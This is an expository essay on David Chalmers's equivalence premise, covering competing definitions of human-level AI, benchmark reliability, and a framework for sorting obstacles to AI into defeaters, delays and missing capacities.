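# The equivalence premise: whether human-level AI will be built, and what could prevent it

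## The claim and the argument it comes from

The equivalence premise is the claim that people will build artificial intelligence at least equal to human intelligence before long, unless something prevents them from using their ability to build it. The philosopher David Chalmers named the premise and used it as the first step of a longer argument about the "singularity", the hypothetical point at which machines begin to design ever more intelligent machines. In 2010, people discussed the idea mostly in internet forums, popular books and workshops outside the universities. *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010) restated the argument as a short list of premises, so that anyone who rejected the conclusion would have to say which premise they thought was false.

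The longer argument goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who pointed out in 1965 that designing machines takes intelligence. A machine more intelligent than any person could therefore design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". This reasoning assumes that the first such machine already exists, and Chalmers saw that the claim that one will exist needs its own support.

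### Three premises

Chalmers works with three labels. "AI" is artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument then has three steps:

1. Equivalence: before long, absent defeaters, there will be AI.
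2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, again absent defeaters.

Together the three premises yield superintelligence within a few centuries, if nothing intervenes. He thought the argument's success might depend largely on the amplification premise, and so on whether more intelligent systems are also proportionately better at designing intelligent systems. The equivalence premise does not depend on this, so someone could accept it and still think that progress will level off near human level. Only the equivalence premise bears on whether human-level AI will arrive at all.

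The premise also requires less than talk of a singularity suggests. A machine that matched an average person would make it true, even if it never outdid a good chemist. Chalmers stipulates that intelligence here is measured by behaviour alone, so the premise doesn't imply that the machine would or wouldn't be conscious.

### "Before long" and "absent defeaters"

Chalmers used "before long" to mean within centuries. He chose the phrase to be conservative, because earlier advocates had predicted decades. Good had predicted an ultraintelligent machine by 2000. The novelist Vernor Vinge, who introduced the term "singularity", expected greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI, once put the singularity at 2021 but later dropped that estimate. Some of these dates came from extending the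 trend in computer speed. Chalmers distrusted that method because he thought the bottleneck was software and that nobody was close to finding the right algorithms. Others came from guesses about when engineers could copy a whole brain in a computer, and his impression was that most neuroscientists found those guesses too optimistic.

Chalmers came closest to saying how many centuries he meant in his 2012 follow-up, *The Singularity: A Reply*. He allowed the rest of this century for simulating individual brain cells and their connections well, another century for whatever internal structure still mattered, and a third for the body and its surroundings, which comes to about the year 2300. He called these seat-of-the-pants estimates, and they apply only to brain emulation.

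Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using their capacities to create intelligent systems. A nuclear war could be what he calls a situational defeater, and a decision to ban the research could be a motivational one. The definition has to be this narrow because, if it covered anything that might prevent AI, the premise that there will be AI unless there are defeaters would be trivially true. A defeater can only block the use of an ability, so if well-funded laboratories tried in peacetime for five hundred years and never worked out how to build a machine as intelligent as a person, the premise would be false.

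Behind this lies a principle about what it is to have a capacity. If someone is able to do a thing, wants to do it enough and is in reasonably favourable circumstances, then they will do it. A pianist who can play a certain sonata will play it, given the wish and a working piano. If she sits down at the piano, fully intending to play, and cannot, we conclude that she never had the ability. Chalmers treats the principle as true by definition, and it gives his arguments for the equivalence premise a common form:

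- Before long, we will have the capacity to do a certain thing.
- Doing that thing would produce human-level AI.
- So, absent defeaters, there will be human-level AI before long.

The emulation argument concerns a working computer model of the human brain. In the evolutionary argument, we infer the capacity to build human-level AI from the fact that natural selection, without any foresight, has already produced human-level intelligence once. In both cases, the step from "we can" to "we will" follows from the definition, so nearly all the evidence has to go into showing that we can, or soon could. A critic who predicts that governments will outlaw the technology may well be right, but that doesn't count against the premise, whereas an argument that nobody will ever find out how to build it does.

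### Between a possibility and a forecast

The equivalence premise is weaker than a dated forecast. A forecast of human-level AI by 2040 is wrong if none exists by the end of that year, whatever the reason. A missed date, a world war or an effective global ban would not refute the premise. Turning the premise into a forecast requires narrowing the time frame and judging how likely the defeaters are.

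The equivalence premise is much stronger than the claim that human-level AI is possible. Physics permits moving a planet into a new orbit, for example, but nobody has reason to expect that in the next few hundred years. If the brain is a physical mechanism, its existence shows that matter can be arranged to be intelligent, and for many people that settles the question of possibility. But the brain's existence does not show that human engineers will learn to arrange matter that way by 2300.

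Chalmers also forecast when human-level AI might arrive. In 2010 he wrote that he would be surprised to see it within the next three decades, or before about 2040, and he put his credence (degree of belief) that it would come before 2100 at "somewhere over one-half". The equivalence premise is a weaker claim than arrival before 2100, so anyone who gives that arrival better than even odds has to give the premise at least the same odds. In practice they should give it noticeably more, because the premise is also true if human-level AI first arrives in 2180, or if a treaty restrains a civilisation that could otherwise have built it.

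The thirty-year estimate now looks cautious, and Chalmers has more or less said so. In a June 2026 interview on Chris Hayes's podcast *Why Is This Happening?* (*Are you a 'PHILOSOPHICAL ZOMBIE'?*), he recalled that as a student he would have said human-level AI might be a hundred years off. He said progress over the last fifteen years had been much faster than he and many others expected, and that people were now seriously asking whether it could arrive in the next five.

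### The routes, and how hard they had proved

Neither the emulation argument nor the evolutionary argument settles how human-level AI will first come about. Chalmers names four routes and allows that there may be more:

- Brain emulation: simulating a brain neuron by neuron.
- Artificial evolution: starting with a population of programs and improving it through variation and selection.
- Direct programming: writing the program for an intelligent system from scratch, perhaps with a large database of knowledge about the world.
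- Machine learning: building an initial system and a learning algorithm, then exposing the system to an environment from which it can learn its way to intelligence.

He doubted that direct programming would be the route to succeed, but he ruled out none of the others. Only one route has to work, so a critic of the premise has to give reasons for thinking that all of them will fail. That is hard, but easier than it looks if the routes share a weakness. For instance, emulation, evolution and learning all need a lot of computing power, so a hard limit on it could hold back all three.

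In 2010, Chalmers acknowledged that "every path to AI has proved surprisingly difficult to date." The pioneers of a method had repeatedly made confident predictions, and disappointment had followed. Many of those predictions had not been obviously unreasonable at the time, so he thought their failure should lower one's confidence. He still judged that the balance of considerations favoured the view that AI "will eventually be possible". Taken literally, this is weaker than the premise requires, since "eventually" could mean a very long time.

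In the early 1990s, when Chalmers was a doctoral student in an AI laboratory, the dominant approach was to code knowledge into machines by hand as explicit rules, as he recounts in the *Why Is This Happening?* interview. The rival approach used neural networks, webs of simple units that learn from examples. Interest in neural networks collapsed around the middle of the decade and stayed low for ten or fifteen years. Then in 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and a couple of students built one that classified images better than any earlier system. Its architecture was close to older designs, and by Chalmers's account the big difference was computing power. An approach can therefore seem dead for over a decade when it needs faster machines, which makes a long disappointment weaker evidence than it seems at the time. This account is also in tension with his 2010 remark that software was the bottleneck and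 hardware trends were a poor guide.

### The symposium of 2012

According to Awret's *Introduction* (2012), the plan for an organised response to Chalmers's paper took shape at a party at the end of a 2010 consciousness conference in Tucson, and the invited and submitted commentaries filled two special issues of the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. Chalmers counts 26 commentaries in his reply. The commentators included nine academic philosophers, eight AI researchers, a physicist, an economist and a neuroscientist.

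Chalmers sorted the commentaries roughly by their attitude to the claim that a singularity is likely. About four wholeheartedly endorsed it, about eleven leaned towards it or were at least sympathetic to the possibility, three were mildly sceptical, and about seven were thoroughly sceptical. He did not place the philosopher Richard Brown, who wrote mainly on consciousness. These numbers are a poor guide to opinion on the equivalence premise, because the contributors were not a random sample and the question was about the singularity as a whole. For example, the economist Robin Hanson is among the mild sceptics, yet Awret reports that Hanson agrees with all three premises. He objected that the conclusion is too weak to be significant.

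Several of the thoroughgoing sceptics disputed the equivalence premise. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield, for example, denied that the brain is computational, and the cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky argued that brains and evolutionary histories may be too complex to reproduce. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander thought that existing systems showed human-level AI to be far off. Chalmers replied that this distance casts doubt on claims about years, and perhaps decades, but does little to undermine a claim about centuries. This is a fair answer, though his defence depends heavily on the long time frame.

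The criticism that moved Chalmers most was about evolution. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom, who were broadly sympathetic to the singularity idea, pointed out that intelligent observers will always find that evolution produced intelligence on their own planet, even if it almost never does so elsewhere. Our existence may therefore be little evidence of how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Because of this worry and the one about complexity, Chalmers made the evolutionary argument secondary and relied mainly on emulation, reasoning that one sound argument for the premise is enough.

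### How current models are trained

The argument therefore relied mainly on emulation, but the fastest progress since then has come from machine learning. A current language model is a large neural network, and training adjusts the strengths of the connections between its units, called weights. In the first stage, pre-training, developers feed the network enormous quantities of text. At each point the network assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so it is close to zero if that probability was near one and large if it was low. An algorithm then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and the process repeats across the whole body of text. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the time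 needed at weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a "base model", which has absorbed a great deal about language and the world but has been trained only to continue a text.

The second stage relies heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model writes whole answers, each answer receives a score, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. In one version, the scores reflect human preferences, usually as predicted by a second model. A newer version replaces that second model with an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical result is correct or code passes its tests. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this removes the need for human feedback, and that useful patterns of reasoning emerge that nobody programmed in. Models trained this way write out long intermediate steps before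 they answer, so each use takes more computation. Bengio and colleagues found that since January 2025 improvements had come increasingly from this later training and from extra computation at the time of use, rather than from larger models alone. The automatic version needs tasks whose answers a program can check, which are plentiful in mathematics and coding but not in much of ordinary human work.

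## Decide what would count as human-level AI

Models trained in these ways are much better at some kinds of work than at others, so whether one has reached human level depends on which work counts and which humans it has to match. This choice can change the forecast date by decades. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) cites a survey that asked AI researchers about two similar-sounding milestones. The median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 69 years earlier than the median date for the full automation of labour.

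A large contract also depends on the definition. Microsoft keeps special access to OpenAI's technology until OpenAI says it has reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), the usual name for general human-level ability. An October 2025 agreement requires an independent panel of experts to verify any such announcement, according to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, so the panel will need a standard for AGI.

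### Which humans, which tasks

Chalmers sets the standard at an average human. Sarma and colleagues list a much stricter definition, which requires a system to match or beat the best human professionals at virtually every cognitive task. Nobody is a leading lawyer, chemist and translator at once, so a machine that met this stricter standard would already outperform every individual person.

The number of tasks matters as much. OpenAI's charter uses the phrase "most economically valuable work", which leaves open how much "most" is and allows a system to fail at the rest. A 1997 definition requires systems usable in "essentially any phase of industrial or military operations" where human intelligence would otherwise be needed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, quotes it in a short history of the term. Under a definition that uses "any" or "every", a system with one persistent weakness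 would not qualify.

Many definitions cover only cognitive tasks, so a machine could satisfy them without being able to do physical tasks such as mending a tap. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) criticises them for leaving out physical skills such as walking. The paper also objects that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so matching it would not make a machine general. This second objection is to the word "general" in AGI. It does not affect the equivalence premise, which only compares machines with people, however general or specialised people turn out to be.

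### Behaviour without a mind

It is harder to decide whether the right behaviour is enough to count as human-level AI. In 1980 the philosopher John Searle asked readers to imagine someone who knows no Chinese, sitting in a room with a rulebook for manipulating Chinese characters. People outside pass in questions, and the person follows the rules to pass back answers that a native speaker might give, without understanding any of it. Searle concluded that a computer wouldn't understand Chinese merely by running a program, since it too would only be manipulating symbols by rule.

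The philosopher Ned Block raised a related objection in 1981, though his was more about intelligence than understanding. He imagined a machine that stores a sensible reply to everything anyone could type in an hour's conversation and looks up the right one each time. It would converse as well as a person, but the only intelligence involved would be that of the programmers who wrote the replies.

Chalmers thinks that a system that copied the brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs would also have a mind. His argument doesn't depend on this, because he stipulates that only behaviour and dispositions to behave matter for it. He reasons that machines with sufficiently intelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they understood anything. Someone who agrees with Searle can therefore accept the equivalence premise and still deny that the resulting machine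 would have a mind.

The word "dispositions" makes the stipulation stricter than it looks, because a disposition includes what a system would do in situations nobody has tried yet. Good results on a fixed set of questions are therefore evidence of human-level behaviour but don't prove it.

### Pigliucci's complaint

In 2009 the philosopher Massimo Pigliucci heard Chalmers give a talk on the singularity in New York and attacked it on his blog, Rationally Speaking, complaining that Chalmers "consistently refused to define" AI, AI+ and AI++. A reader commented that Chalmers does define them, and linked to a video of the talk. Chalmers's 2010 paper does define them, by comparison with an average human, the most intelligent human and a mouse.

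Those definitions assume that any system has a place on a single scale of intelligence, and Pigliucci's second complaint was about this assumption. He wrote that intelligence is notoriously hard to measure as a quantity, and that without a measurement nobody could tell AI from AI+. By his account, Chalmers answered that the argument needed only some quantity "G", linked to a set of cognitive capacities, which Pigliucci found hopelessly unspecific.

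Chalmers's paper states the argument without the word "intelligence", using two capacities, G and H. G is a specific capacity, and a system with more of it is at least proportionately better at creating systems that have it. Chalmers's example is programming ability. H is a capacity that people care about, such as some kind of reasoning, and it rises when G rises far enough. If people can build systems with more G than they have themselves, those systems can build others with more still, and H will rise along with G, absent defeaters.

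This is a good reply for the argument for superintelligence, but it helps the equivalence premise less. Without a single scale, "at least as intelligent as an average human" becomes many claims, one for each capacity, and some came true long ago (machines passed people at arithmetic before most living people were born). To make it a single claim again, someone has to say which capacities count and how much of each is enough.

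### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed attempt to do so. It defines AGI as a system that at least matches a well-educated adult in both the range of its mental abilities and its skill at each. Its test is based on Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a classification of human mental abilities that psychologists developed from more than a century of test results by looking at which abilities vary together. The test covers ten broad domains from the theory, each worth ten points, and a score of 100 counts as AGI. Within each domain, testers set tasks for narrower abilities, much as a psychologist would with a person.

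| Domain (10 points each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

Both OpenAI models scored zero for storing new memories, which includes recalling the name of someone they met yesterday. They also scored zero out of four for not making up facts.

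Weighting the domains equally is a choice, and adding up their scores can hide a serious gap. A system with full marks in every domain except memory storage, where it scored zero, would total 90 but could not learn a new colleague's name. A score of 100 is also a higher standard than Chalmers's. Calculus alone is worth two points, so many ordinary adults would fall short. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skills and touch, and they warn that the score doesn't directly predict automation.

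### Ordinary people and Einstein

Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis co-founded the AI company DeepMind, but they propose very different tests. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028*, Legg's "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically perform. His "full AGI" covers the whole range of human cognition, including devising new scientific theories and composing symphonies. Frontier Voices' profile *Shane Legg* says his working criterion for minimal AGI is that the system no longer makes the kinds of mistakes on mental tasks that would surprise us in a person. This criterion is somewhat vague, since people are surprised by different things, but it's close to what Chalmers means by AI.

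Legg's definition has drawn criticism for being too easy to meet. He wrote on social media that by AGI he meant "better than typical human performance" on nearly all the mental tasks that people can usually do. In *No Virginia AGI is not imminent*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called this a subtle redefinition that moved the goalposts from what he and Legg had publicly discussed a year earlier.

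Hassabis proposes a much harder test. He would train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity on its own, as Einstein did in 1915. "If that is possible, that would be AGI," he said, according to Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO*. Taken literally, this means that a system that passes counts as AGI, but it leaves open whether a system that fails could also count. Almost every human would fail, including most of the physicists of 1911. A system that passed would be close to Chalmers's AI+, so a sceptic who says that AI is nowhere near Hassabis's standard hasn't yet given a reason to reject the equivalence premise.

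### The case that it already exists

In a 2026 comment in *Nature*, Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks argued that current language models already have human-level general intelligence. If they are right, the equivalence premise is already true and only Chalmers's later premises remain in dispute.

Chen and colleagues started from a common definition, a system that can do "almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do", and sorted the evidence into three tiers, which Erika Johnson describes in an article for the University of California. The lowest tier requires basic literacy and adequate conversation. The next requires gold-medal performance at olympiads, PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and competent creative and practical reasoning. The top tier requires revolutionary discoveries. The researchers judged that leading models had reached the first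 two tiers, and they didn't require the third because hardly any human reaches it. The evidence for conversation includes a 2025 experiment in which judges identified GPT-4.5 as human 73% of the time, more often than they did the actual humans.

Much of their case is that we should judge AI by the standards we apply to people. We credit other people with intelligence because of what they say and do, without looking inside their heads. People have false memories, so making things up shouldn't disqualify a model. Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech, so a body that moves isn't necessary either. They also argued that intelligence doesn't require goals of one's own, because an oracle that gave accurate answers only when asked would still be intelligent.

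Alfredo Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a reply in the same journal, denied that the two cases are alike. Nobody fully understands how human minds produce their behaviour, whereas engineers built language models and know that they work by statistically predicting tokens. He argued that this principle is enough to explain what the models do, so there is no need to suppose that they are intelligent. But by this test no machine could ever count as intelligent, because some mechanism will always account for its behaviour, and people would no longer count either if neuroscientists fully explained the brain.

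The philosopher Tim Maudlin made a better version of the point in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argued that outputs are only evidence of intelligence, since Block's look-up table shows that something with no intelligence can produce the same outputs. We know that other people have brains like ours, so we can reasonably infer more from their answers than from a machine's. This seems right about what we can infer, but it doesn't affect the equivalence premise, because Chalmers has stipulated that only outputs and dispositions matter. Another commenter, Daniel Story, pointed out that Chen and colleagues are inconsistent in defining AGI by what humans can do and then calling it an anthropocentric bias to require what humans do with their bodies.

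The reply that does bear on the premise is *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus. They said that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that high test scores don't establish such competence. In one experiment they describe, language models often rated the reliability of news sources as people did. But when the evidence was limited or conflicting, people tended to withhold judgment, while the models gave confident verdicts. This difference is behavioural, so it counts even under Chalmers's stipulation.

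Some of their other evidence is weaker. They point out that only a minority of firms report meaningful returns from AI, but firms can be slow to use a capable system. They also played down early AI proofs of open mathematical problems as rapid recombination of known techniques, but AI systems have since solved far more famous problems.

### How tests mislead

The dispute would be easier to settle if test scores were reliable. One common problem is contamination, where the training data included the test questions or close copies of them. In The Yale Review's *Jagged Intelligence*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell gives the example of GPT-4, which did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021 and much worse on later ones.

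The questions can also be faulty. SWE-bench Verified was a standard test of whether a model could fix real bugs in published software, but OpenAI stopped reporting results on it in February 2026. Landgrebe and Smith (2026) describe the audit behind the decision in *Why machines will still not rule the world*. OpenAI's staff reviewed 138 problems that a strong model could not solve reliably and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them (about 82), including tests that rejected correct solutions. They also found that models from several developers could reproduce some of the reference solutions from memory, a sign of contamination.

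Landgrebe and Smith, who think human-level AI is impossible, use the audit to argue that benchmark scores exaggerate what models can do. The evidence only partly supports this, because contamination raises scores while tests that reject correct answers lower them. The auditors looked only at problems the model had trouble with, so the 59.4% figure is a poor guide to how common flaws were in the benchmark as a whole.

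Even a clean test can mislead when a system's abilities are uneven. Among people, skill at one task usually predicts skill at similar ones, so examiners can test a few topics and infer competence in the rest. They also assume that the candidate hasn't memorised much of the internet. Mitchell describes a study in which Apple researchers added an irrelevant remark to simple word problems, for instance that five of the kiwis someone picked were smaller than average. Every model they tested did substantially worse. That was in 2025, and models have become much better at mathematics since, but it is still useful to change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the answer changes.

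### One model, three standards

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks against the main kinds of definition. On evidence from 2024 and 2025, the claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under the method of Hendrycks and colleagues or François Chollet's view of intelligence as efficiency in learning new skills. It could not be judged under economic definitions, because evidence that machines were replacing workers was lacking. Aguilera Briones did the scoring alone, so other judges might disagree on details.

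The same thing happens with a single model. GPT-5 is no longer among the strongest, but it has a published profile to work from.

It meets or comes close to the standard of Chen and colleagues, which is broad and often expert competence. It gets full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, nine for knowledge and seven for reasoning. Its zero for memory storage needn't count against it. David Duffy, a commenter at Daily Nous, said such gaps don't show a lack of general intelligence, and compared them to neurological conditions like Korsakoff's syndrome, which leaves people unable to retain new memories.

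GPT-5 falls 43 points short of the standard set by Hendrycks and colleagues. Any successor that still stored no new memories would also fall short, however good it was at everything else.

Hassabis's test is whether an AI could derive general relativity. GPT-5 learned from texts that explain the theory, so deriving it would not show that the model could have discovered it. Somebody would have to train a new model only on texts written before the theory, and if that model failed, the reason might be that it had too little text to learn from.

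The definition that best fits the equivalence premise is close to Legg's minimal AGI. Chalmers asks for the behaviour of an average human, who may know no calculus and will never discover a law of physics, but who can remember instructions from a few days ago. A machine meets that standard if it can do nearly all the mental work that an ordinary adult can do from a desk, about as well and for weeks at a time, whether or not it understands the work. GPT-5 fell short, most clearly on memory. Its successors are much stronger, and judging them requires giving them several weeks of ordinary, unfamiliar work.

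## Sort each obstacle: defeater, missing capacity or delay

Suppose that in 2300 no machine can do the desk work of an ordinary adult. Whether this refutes the equivalence premise depends on the reason, so when someone points to an obstacle, we need to know what kind it is.

Chalmers divides defeaters into situational ones, which lie in people's circumstances, and motivational ones, which lie in their will. The situational defeaters are resource shortages and disasters, such as a global war or a runaway accident with nanotechnology. The motivational defeaters are disinclination, where people could build AI but don't care to, and active prevention by legal, financial or military means. He thought that if anything prevented AI, it would most likely be a motivational defeater.

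### Two questions to ask

The test comes from Chalmers's principle about capacities, which he set out in a footnote to his 2010 paper. To apply it, take one obstacle at a time, assume that nothing else stands in the way, and fix the end of the period (here 2300). Then ask:

1. With the obstacle in place, would people still build human-level AI by the end of the period? If so, the obstacle is a delay.
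2. If not, would they build it by then if they wanted it enough and had reasonably favourable circumstances? If so, the obstacle is a defeater. If not, they are missing the capacity.

A delay changes only the date. A defeater stops human-level AI from being built but leaves the premise true, while a missing capacity makes the premise false. In the 2012 symposium, for example, the philosopher Jesse Prinz suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons might finish us off before any singularity. These are all defeaters, so Chalmers could reply "Perhaps so, perhaps not" and say he was happy enough with the limited conclusion that there will be a singularity absent defeaters.

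Obstacles can also combine. Suppose an embargo on computer chips lasts 150 years, and a necessary algorithm takes 150 years of unhindered work to find. Either alone would be a delay, but one after the other they would use up the whole period. The embargo would then count as a defeater, since without it people would have finished in time.

"Capacity" has to include the capacity to find out how to build human-level AI as well as to build it once we know how. Chalmers's emulation argument is a little careless about this. One of its steps is that we will have the capacity to emulate the brain before long, and the argument allows for defeaters only in its conclusion. Taken strictly, that step would be false if a war in 2050 kept us from ever acquiring the capacity. Chalmers can't have meant this, since one of his examples of a defeater is a nuclear war that sets back our technological capacity.

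### Can a capable person try and fail?

The test is close to an old theory of ability that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) calls the conditional analysis. On this theory, you have the ability to do something if and only if you would do it if you tried. Philosophers have found counterexamples, two of which matter here.

A good golfer may miss an easy putt even though she tried and the conditions were fine, and we still think she had the ability. This is also a problem for Chalmers's principle, which implies that she lacked the ability, the motivation or the right conditions. It is less of a problem over three centuries, because people will make many attempts. A golfer who sinks four putts in five will miss ten in a row only about once in ten million times. But that calculation assumes that the putts are independent, and AI laboratories copy each other. If they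 all pursued the same mistaken idea, a hundred failures might give us little more evidence than one.

In the other counterexample, from Keith Lehrer, someone has a pathological aversion to small red sweets. She would take one if she chose to, but she cannot bring herself to choose to, so it seems wrong to say that she is able to take one. A civilisation with an unshakeable horror of thinking machines would be in a similar position, and we might ordinarily say that it was unable to build them. Under Chalmers's definition, the horror is a motivational defeater, however deep it goes, so the premise could still be true.

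### An idea that nobody ever has

Human-level AI might depend on an idea that no human will ever think of. That would be a missing capacity rather than a defeater in Chalmers's sense, which keeps people from using an ability they have. Researchers would fail even with money, peace and the will to succeed. Forecasters often call such a gap a defeater too, but they mean only that it would stop AI from arriving.

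Chalmers makes the same distinction when he discusses progress beyond human level. He considers the possibility that humans are not intelligent enough to create anything more intelligent than themselves. He calls this a "structural" obstacle and separates it from situational and motivational defeaters. A missing capacity that kept us from reaching human-level AI would also be a structural obstacle.

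A critic who predicts such a gap must show that it will last until 2300 and block every route. Igor Aleksander, one of the sceptics in the 2012 symposium, argued that designing a system more intelligent than ourselves would require complete knowledge of how our own minds work. Chalmers replied that people might reach human level by brute-force emulation, without much theoretical understanding, and work out the theory afterwards by experimenting on the result. If he's right, we could have the capacity to build human-level AI even if we lack a theory of intelligence for a very long time.

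Published forecasts often leave out some defeaters and keep others. The survey *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) asked researchers when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It told them to assume that science would continue "without major negative disruption" and to consider feasibility rather than adoption. This rules out a world war, but a researcher who expected a global ban had to guess whether it counted as a disruption. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Their forecast therefore excludes one motivational defeater but still allows for war.

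Other forecasts allow for every kind of obstacle. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published in June 2026, the median superforecaster (someone with an exceptional record of predictions) gave an 80% chance that AI would reach a demanding professional milestone this century. The other 20% includes a treaty that stops the research, a problem nobody can solve and a success in 2110. Only the unsolvable problem would count against the equivalence premise, and we can't tell from the forecast how much of the 20% it accounts for.

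### When resources run short

Resource limits are the hardest obstacles to classify. Chalmers lists them as situational defeaters in his reply to the symposium, but in the 2010 footnote he says they could be either circumstances that keep people from using a capacity or circumstances that mean they never had it, and that the line between the two is blurry. The distinction matters a good deal for judging the premise, although Chalmers adds there that it "will not matter much for our purposes". The premise is still true if a lack of resources only keeps people from using their capacity to build human-level AI, but false if it means they never had that capacity.

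The literature on abilities distinguishes general from specific ability. A trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet has the general ability to serve, but not the specific ability, because she isn't in a position to serve now. The premise is about something like general ability. A laboratory that knows how to build human-level AI but cannot buy the chips is like this player, and the shortage is a defeater. A laboratory that has plenty of chips but doesn't know what to run on them is missing a capacity, like someone who is standing on the court with a racquet but has never learned to play.

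But suppose the only workable design needs more energy than people could collect in a thousand years. It would be odd to say that we could build the machine and merely lacked the electricity. The chip shortage is different because people could decide to build more chip factories within the period, just as they could build more power stations. A shortage of either is therefore a circumstance. If no amount of effort would produce a necessary resource in time, people lack the capacity to build the machine.

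A project that took half of the world's income for fifty years would fall somewhere in between. It would be physically possible, but the world could spare the money only under extraordinarily favourable conditions, not reasonably favourable ones. It is sensible to specify in advance how large a budget counts as reasonable.

### Is the claim empty?

Chalmers defines a defeater narrowly, so that failure to build AI in good conditions would still refute the premise. This is his reply to the worry that nobody could refute the claim "There will be AI unless something prevents it."

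Philosophers of science have argued for decades about a similar problem. Many generalisations outside physics hold only "ceteris paribus", or other things being equal. Birds can fly, but not with a broken wing, and nobody could list everything that might ground a bird. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ceteris Paribus Laws* explains the dilemma this creates. The generalisation is false without the qualification, but with an unlimited one it seems to mean only that birds can fly except when they can't. Marc Lange gives the example of a person who claims she can run a four-minute mile but adds an exception after each failure, such as "not on this track" or "not on sunny Tuesdays in March", until it is clear that she hasn't claimed anything.

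In 1995 Paul Pietroski and Georges Rey proposed a solution. On their account, anyone who uses the qualification promises that each exception can be explained by something we could confirm without relying on the exception itself. If a bird fails to fly, a broken wing is a good explanation, because we can see it on an X-ray and it also explains why the bird is in pain. "Something must have interfered" is a bad explanation, because the only evidence for it is that the bird didn't fly.

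Most of Chalmers's defeaters pass this test easily. A nuclear war leaves ruined cities whether or not anyone was working on AI, and a ban leaves laws, inspectors and prosecutions. Motivation is the weak point. After any failure, a defender of the premise could repeat the runner's excuse and say that people hadn't wanted human-level AI enough, because otherwise they would have spent more. To prevent this, we have to measure motivation by something other than the result, such as budgets and the number of researchers. If spending stayed near its present level for two centuries and nobody succeeded, lack of motivation would be a poor defence.

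A claim can be false even if every exception to it has an independent explanation. John Earman and John Roberts showed this in 1999 with a made-up law that, other things being equal, all spherical bodies conduct electricity. Whenever a sphere fails to conduct, its molecular structure explains why, and the same structure explains other facts about it, such as how it responds to heat. Every exception therefore has an independent explanation, but being round has nothing to do with conducting electricity. They concluded that the condition in a law also has to be relevant to the result.

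The same goes for the equivalence premise. Someone could claim that, absent defeaters, people will build a perpetual-motion machine by 2300. If a world war broke out in 2100, they would have a real, well-documented excuse, but the claim would still be false, because no amount of peaceful effort would have produced the machine. Chalmers's narrow definition therefore answers the charge that the premise is empty, but it gives no reason to believe the premise. For that we need evidence that trying to build human-level AI would succeed, which the arguments from emulation, evolution and machine learning are meant to provide.

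### Eight obstacles

The table applies the test to eight commonly raised obstacles and sorts them by kind, without assessing how likely each one is.

| Obstacle | Verdict for the period to 2300 | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear war | Situational defeater, if research never recovers in time | If research recovers in time, it is a delay |
| World ban | Motivational defeater, if it holds | If it lapses or leaks early enough, it is a delay |
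| Loss of interest | Motivational defeater, if it lasts | If interest returns early enough, it is a delay |
| Chip shortage | Delay, since people can build factories | If it lasts for most of the period, it is a situational defeater |
| Exhausted text data | Delay, if other data, better methods or another route can take over | If every route needs more text than people can produce, it is a missing capacity |
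| Missing algorithm | Delay, if someone finds it or another route works without it | If nobody finds it and every route needs it, it is a missing capacity |
| Non-physical mind | Missing capacity, if it shapes behaviour and nobody can reproduce its effects | If it has no effect on behaviour, it is no obstacle |
| Physical limit on computation | Missing capacity, if every route needs more than the limit allows | If one route needs less, it is no obstacle |

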